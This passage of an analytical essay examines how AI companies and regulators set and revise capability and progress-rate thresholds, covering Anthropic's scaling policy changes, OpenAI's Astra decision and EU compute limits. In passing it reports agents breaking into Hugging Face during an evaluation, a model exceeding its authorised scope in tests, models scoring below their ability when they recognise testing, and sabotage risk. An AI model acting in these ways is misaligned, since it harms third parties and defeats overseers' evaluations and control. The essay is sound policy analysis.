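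Refitting the baseline every year would hide an acceleration. Suppose the pace of progress rises by half each year, and an alarm sounds when it reaches twice the previous year's pace. The ratio is 1.5 every year, so the alarm never sounds, even though progress after five years is 7.6 times as fast as at the start. If the first year stays as the baseline, the ratio passes two after two years and the alarm sounds. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for this reason.

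However, they leave open whether that period should be 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, and a company free to choose between them could determine whether it had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's progress before April 2024 was slower by the same ratio that Ho and colleagues found for the industry, a baseline from those earlier years would raise the ratio for Mythos from 2.66 to about 5.2, just over the threshold. This calculation is rough because the two slopes come from different versions of the index.

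The shape of the trend is also disputed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with curves that eventually flatten, treating base models and reasoning separately. In this account, gains from base models began to slow soon after the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, reasoning drove most of the progress that followed, and progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough. The curves assume this plateau, so they can't be evidence for it. METR's later estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5, with no sign of a plateau. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* also predicts a slowdown, in 2026 or 2027. Forecasters need to choose between these curves, but an alarm can work without that choice as long as its baseline stays fixed.

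### Does a rate mean anything without a proper scale?

Every rule so far assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress, which Lewis denies. Anterola and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a benchmark can miss parts of capability and still measure how fast capability changes. That is true only if the benchmark's units keep the same meaning as scores rise, so their argument relies on the assumption Lewis disputes.

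The capability index rises in nearly a straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards. Ho and colleagues found that a simple formula converts one into the other fairly well:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

If capability on the index rises by a steady 0.55 a year, the horizon is multiplied by 7.6 each year. A horizon of 10 minutes grows to 76 minutes after one year and 579 after two, so the first year adds 66 minutes and the second adds 503. An alert that triggers when the gain in minutes is at least five times the previous year's would therefore trigger every year, even though capability on the index is not accelerating.

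Anterola and colleagues avoid this by taking the logarithm of any measure that grows exponentially. The index and the horizon then show much the same trend, and one reader replied to Lewis that they express the same thing in different units. Lewis agrees that the graphs are essentially the same, but says this doesn't show which units are right. If minutes were the right units, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He finds that absurd, and suggests that the growth may look exponential because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them.

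Lewis argues more specifically that the 2024 acceleration may be an error common to both measures. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and reasoning. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate models more sharply. METR's task set has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones, and its trend bends at about that point. Steady progress could look faster after either change. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks are also compatible with a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

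As their main check, Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks, and the yearly rise stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the trials. This shows that no small group of tests produces the trend. It doesn't show whether the shift towards reasoning contributes to the trend, because a random selection of benchmarks would still contain that shift.

The best reply to Lewis is that an alarm can work with an imperfect scale, as long as people choose the scale in advance and don't change it. A smooth distortion in the scale would make steady progress look like a gentle curve, not a sudden bend. A sudden bend would mean that either the pace has changed or the scale has a kink at that score.

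Companies that lag behind the leader could help to tell these explanations apart. If the scale has a kink, a company a year behind will show the same bend a year later, when its models reach the same score. If a new method has sped up the whole industry, the trends of the leader and the laggard will bend at about the same date, at different scores. If AI has sped up research at one company only, the other companies will reach that score later without a bend in their trends. Without such a comparison, the 2024 bend is weak evidence that an alert from any particular trigger would have been correct.

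### More computing power or faster research?

A company can also speed up temporarily by training a much larger model. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises by 0.168 each time the amount of calculation used to train a model, called training compute, grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Ten times the compute adds 0.39, or about eight months of normal progress. If a company made that jump within three months, on top of its usual gains, it would appear to progress at 3.8 times the trend rate. This could apply to Mythos, which *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes as a new, big base model.

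Compute is a less convincing explanation for an acceleration that lasts. Doubling the pace for a whole year through compute alone would take about 26 times as much as the company would otherwise have used by then, and 26 times as much again the next year. But the estimate behind these figures is weak, because it comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 1 and 50 a year. That range is too wide to tell how much of a modest acceleration comes from compute and how much from better methods.

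The later Claude Opus 4.7 shows why one model isn't enough to establish a trend. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's analysis, which fitted a line rising 13.6 points a year to eight models. Mythos was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. The commenter concludes that Mythos probably hadn't accelerated Anthropic's research enough to improve Opus. That may be right, but models take months to develop, so Opus 4.7 may have come too early to show any benefit.

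Anthropic saw an upward bend at Mythos. According to a summary of its report, *Claude Mythos Preview*, the slope became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, and the company attributed the change to human research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's reason, which is that the people responsible for the advances said in interviews that AI had not helped significantly. Interviews are a sensible start, but they cover only the gains the company could identify, and staff may overlook many small time savings.

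Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether AI systems are also improving unusually fast at AI research itself. *TasteVal* provides some evidence of this. It tracks a "compute multiplier" and tests for a break at every model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side. For each date it compares one straight line through all the data, on a logarithmic scale, with separate lines before and after:

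F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate lines. The date with the largest F marks the break. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every three months afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). Treating the break date as known narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, so part of the uncertainty comes from searching for the date.

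The break also appears when the multiplier is plotted against Epoch's index instead of time. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 afterwards. Judgement about experiments may therefore have started to improve faster than general capability, and if so, an alarm on the general index would not detect the acceleration. Lewis's objection applies here too, because a change in either scale could produce the same break.

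Anterola and colleagues add that a faster pace may need a response whatever its cause, since there is less time to adapt defences against misuse. This is a good reason not to delay the first response while people argue about the cause. The cause still matters for what comes next, because an acceleration that depends on compute will end when the money or chips run out, whereas one that comes from AI doing research could reinforce itself.

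Data on inputs could help to separate these causes, and some of it would be available before the resulting models are.

| Input | What it would help to show | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experimental compute | Whether a jump in scores followed a jump in scale | Auditors with access to company logs, using records from cloud and chip suppliers |
| Research spending and staff | Whether people and money explain the faster pace | Financial auditors, if companies separate research from other costs |
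| Share of research done by AI | Whether AI could be causing the acceleration | Auditors who can sample projects and inspect the work |

The share of research done by AI is the most relevant of these and the hardest to verify. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what Anthropic meant by reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. If it meant that an hour of each employee's work was now worth as much as four hours had been before, Redwood would expect advanced AI much sooner. Other measurements have been far lower. Lewis notes that METR's studies of programmers, with somewhat earlier models, found that AI made them anywhere from about 20% slower to 20% faster.

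Even a real fourfold speedup on some tasks may not make research four times as fast. If AI speeds up half of the work fourfold and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. An auditor would learn more from a larger version of METR's pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which randomly assigned similar research projects to teams with a newer or older model and compared how long the projects took.

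Outside auditors would also need to see models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos uses the company's own version of the capability index, with a different selection of benchmarks, so outsiders can't check the result against Epoch's public scores. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. They would prefer to date each model from when staff could first use it. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a monitor that relies on public releases will start six months late, in addition to the three-month delay in Ho and colleagues' simulation.

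## Have thresholds set in advance for AI held as models approached them?

Anterola and colleagues propose a fivefold limit, a common minimum taken from thresholds that AI companies had already published. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, the leading companies agreed to say in advance which risks they would treat as intolerable. METR later compared 12 published policies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

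The table shows the main thresholds in the 8 July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Company | Subject | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Level |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can stand in for a world-leading specialist | Level |
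| Anthropic | AI research | Models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost | Level |
| Anthropic | AI research | The pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Rate |
| OpenAI | Cyber attacks ("Critical") | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | Level |
| OpenAI | AI research | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Rate |
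| Google DeepMind | Cyber attacks | A model helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm | Level |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | AI progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Rate |

A capability level suits thresholds for weapons because the danger depends on what a model can do, however quickly it learned to do it. The companies use a rate for AI research because they fear a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Google DeepMind's rate specifies neither a ratio nor a period, so nobody could prove that a model had crossed it. OpenAI's rate has a fixed baseline, the pace of 2024. Anthropic changed its baseline twice in 2026.

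### Anthropic's doubling test

In February 2026 the test was whether AI had compressed two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant progress in the models' overall capabilities. The company now compared that progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Gains compound, so if computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

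In July Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must also be at least twice the fastest pace the company has seen over three or more generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year and would now have slowed to 6 without AI, but is 12 with it. That meets the April test because it is double the expected pace, but it fails the July test, which would require 20 points a year.

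Anthropic's reason is that AI which only offsets a slowdown may sustain the trend without accelerating it, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but someone has to decide when AI's help became significant. On Ho and colleagues' scale, double the pace before April 2024 would be 0.70 a year, and double the pace after it would be 1.38. If Anthropic judges that AI contributed little until 2026, it can use the faster years as its baseline. The condition on causes is easier to meet, because automated research need only plausibly account for much of the doubling.

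### A running total that triggered a test

Anthropic also used to have a threshold for how much change could accumulate before it had to test a model again. It measured this change by effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the gains from better methods. The original 2023 policy required a new assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or when there had been three months of improvements made after training.

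The tests were also supposed to leave a sixfold buffer. If a model trained with 100 units of effective compute passed, the dangerous level should lie beyond 600 units, and the next test would be due at 400. The count towards the next test restarted after each assessment, which was harmless as long as every assessment used the same capability threshold.

Anthropic did not fully keep to this schedule. It completed one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one subject to establish the buffer. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer. It argued that the short interval had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to justify a precise buffer. The second argument is strong, but a six-month interval means a new capability could go undetected for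 longer.

The current policy replaces the multiple, which anyone with the training figures could have checked, with Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

### Thresholds that led to safeguards

The lower weapons thresholds did change how companies acted. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for known weapons, so it treated the threshold as crossed and applied stronger safeguards. That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Both companies acted because they were unsure, which is the safer rule when nobody can measure the capability precisely. They could still release the models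 with the required safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and better protection of the model's weights.

A sharp limit is hard to apply to noisy measurements. Anthropic ran trials of how much its models helped experts to write protocols, having set a twofold improvement as the warning level. Anterola and colleagues report improvements of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the true figure for Opus 4.5 could easily have been above two. A model may also score below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

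A threshold can also fail because of its wording. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that this model and "many models already" met a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons. It added that this reading did not match the risks the policy was about and that it would probably change the text, which it did on 26 May. To meet the new version, a model must be able to guide a well-resourced team through the whole project in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

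Anthropic changed the threshold after models had reached it, much as engineers reinterpreted O-ring damage before the Challenger accident. Anthropic may still be right that the old wording was poor. It published its reasoning and a marked-up copy of the changes, so biosecurity specialists can judge whether the new threshold describes the danger better. But the new threshold would have been easier to trust if Anthropic had written it before any model met the old one.

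### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

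On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

Anthropic now promises to delay "highly capable" models in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. It can still choose to pause in other circumstances. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic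 concludes it has crossed the threshold for AI research, so when Anthropic made the doubling test harder to meet in July, it also made these promises harder to trigger.

Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

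One way to separate evidence from pressure is to ask whether a company would have made the same change without competitors. Anthropic might well have allowed more time for tests or rewritten the weapons threshold even without them. It would have had no such reason to weaken the pause pledge, since it did not claim that its models had turned out to be safer. That change followed competitive pressure, or at least the expectation of it. The argument about competitors could still be correct, but competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping is difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions.

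The February policy also dropped cyber attacks as a category. In the 2025 version, Anthropic had listed them as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold and safeguards were unclear. The company has continued to test for these abilities, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no test result now commits it to act. Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, but that doesn't explain why cyber attacks are not among them.

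Some revisions have made the policy stricter. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request an external review of a risk report.

### Astra and its successor

OpenAI already had a cyber threshold in place when it needed one. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited two signs of growing risk: the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level.

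*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI could easily have raised the Critical threshold as a model neared it, but the threshold held for the first model to reach it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the model Critical on 1 September, and its description of that level closely followed the wording of April 2025.

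The response was restricted access. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Anterola and colleagues offer a way to think about such a decision. They calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

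and multiply the harm that AI makes possible by a factor for how widely people can use the model. If ordinary public access would add $400 million a year and restricted access reduced exposure to a twentieth, the addition would be $20 million. A dangerous model can therefore be acceptable under tight restrictions. However, they have less evidence for the effect of restrictions than for any other part of the calculation, and a jailbreak or a theft of the weights could undo it.

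OpenAI held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says more generally that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

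This decision was about the model's behaviour, and the capability thresholds in the table would not have required it. A model's capability does not determine whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI seems to have followed evidence, because its own tests had found a fault and it accepted a commercial cost. But it tightened its standards after the Hugging Face incident had already caused harm.

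### Who declares a crossing?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and the public report leaves out important information. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether a model has crossed that threshold and whether the missing information is important.

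OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. At both companies, the people who announce that a model has crossed a threshold are responsible for a business that bears the consequences. The Astra decision shows that they will sometimes announce a crossing anyway. But outsiders see only the crossings that companies declare, so they can't tell how many a stricter judge would have found.

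OpenAI has since proposed limits that all companies would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next piece of text)

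A model that gives every correct piece of a text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. Perplexity on a private text that never changes could serve as a fixed baseline.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into pieces of different lengths. If two models each give a passage a total probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a model that splits it into 250 pieces has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, while one that splits it into 200 has a perplexity of 2⁵, or 32. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published values for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would have. The limits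 could change as confidence in safety methods grows and as human abilities develop.

### Legal limits on computing power

Legislators have looked for quantities that are easier to check. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then take extra steps, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but it may argue that its model is an exception. The threshold is a fixed level of total training computation, set before anyone tests what the model can do.

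The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, whereas a capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues also prefer compute for a global pause mechanism because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

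Better methods make any such figure less effective over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that would have needed 10²⁵ calculations needs only 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, so a developer can build an equally capable model at a twenty-seventh of the legal limit. Meanwhile, the largest models have used more computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that their training compute grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, if the largest training run were exactly at the limit today, the largest run three years later would use over 90 times the limit.

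The law lets the European Commission amend the limit through a delegated act, without the full legislative process. To keep the limit at the same capability, the Commission would have to lower it as methods improve, but companies whose ordinary products now exceed it will ask for a higher one. The power to amend therefore doesn't guarantee that the limit will keep marking the same capability.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of capability tests to update the computing limit. Whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than its predecessors, regulators would lower the limit to keep it tied to the same level of capability. If the necessary computing fell from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, for example, they could cut the limit to a quarter. This would require tests that remain valid for years, which are hard to make.

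California and New York instead define their thresholds by level of harm. Their laws require companies to mitigate risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That limit won't become outdated as methods improve, but nobody can observe it in a model before the harm occurs, so companies have to translate it into capabilities. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for these laws.

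### Should crossing a threshold trigger a response automatically?

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will take a stated step. Making one lets people choose the step before a launch or a large investment depends on it, and it makes retreat visible. Critics could object to Anthropic's change in February because the earlier pledge was in writing. Anthropic says one past success of its policy was that it forced difficult safety work to get done. Anterola and colleagues add that common thresholds would reduce the pressure on careful companies to match the weakest.

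In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review published in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise caution about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They consider indicators useful for structuring continuing assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary.

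Their historical evidence is that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. But hardly anyone had promised to do anything when a model passed those exams. Researchers also watched the Christmas Island pipistrelle decline without having agreed on a point at which to act. If anything, these cases show that indicators alone don't produce a response, which is an argument for agreeing on a response in advance.

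Their point about specifying thresholds has better support. Anthropic found that its weapons threshold covered models it did not consider dangerous in the way the threshold intended, and admits that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". An automatic halt under either threshold could have been a serious mistake. OpenAI's Critical level is a counterexample, since it still described a recognisable danger 17 months after publication, but one success doesn't show that other thresholds can be written equally well.

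The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears, because both sides have supported triggers for reassessment. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers that would make decision-makers reassess their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's old fourfold rule was an automatic trigger of this kind. The two sides differ over whether crossing a threshold should also require something expensive, such as delaying a model.

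Events in 2026 partly support both sides. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. No published threshold required the delay, so a company can slow down at its own discretion. OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, though this hurt its competitive position, but it did so only after serious incidents. Advocates of if-then commitments want companies to act before such incidents occur.

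Better evidence could come from comparing how long companies take to add safeguards after the first sign of a dangerous ability. Cyber attacks are a good test case, because OpenAI has a threshold with required safeguards and Anthropic has none. If companies with commitments act sooner on models of similar ability, that would support automatic responses. If they act no sooner, or spend the time arguing over definitions, Sarma and colleagues would have the stronger case. The comparison would need the dates of internal test results, which companies rarely publish, and would have to account for other differences between the companies.
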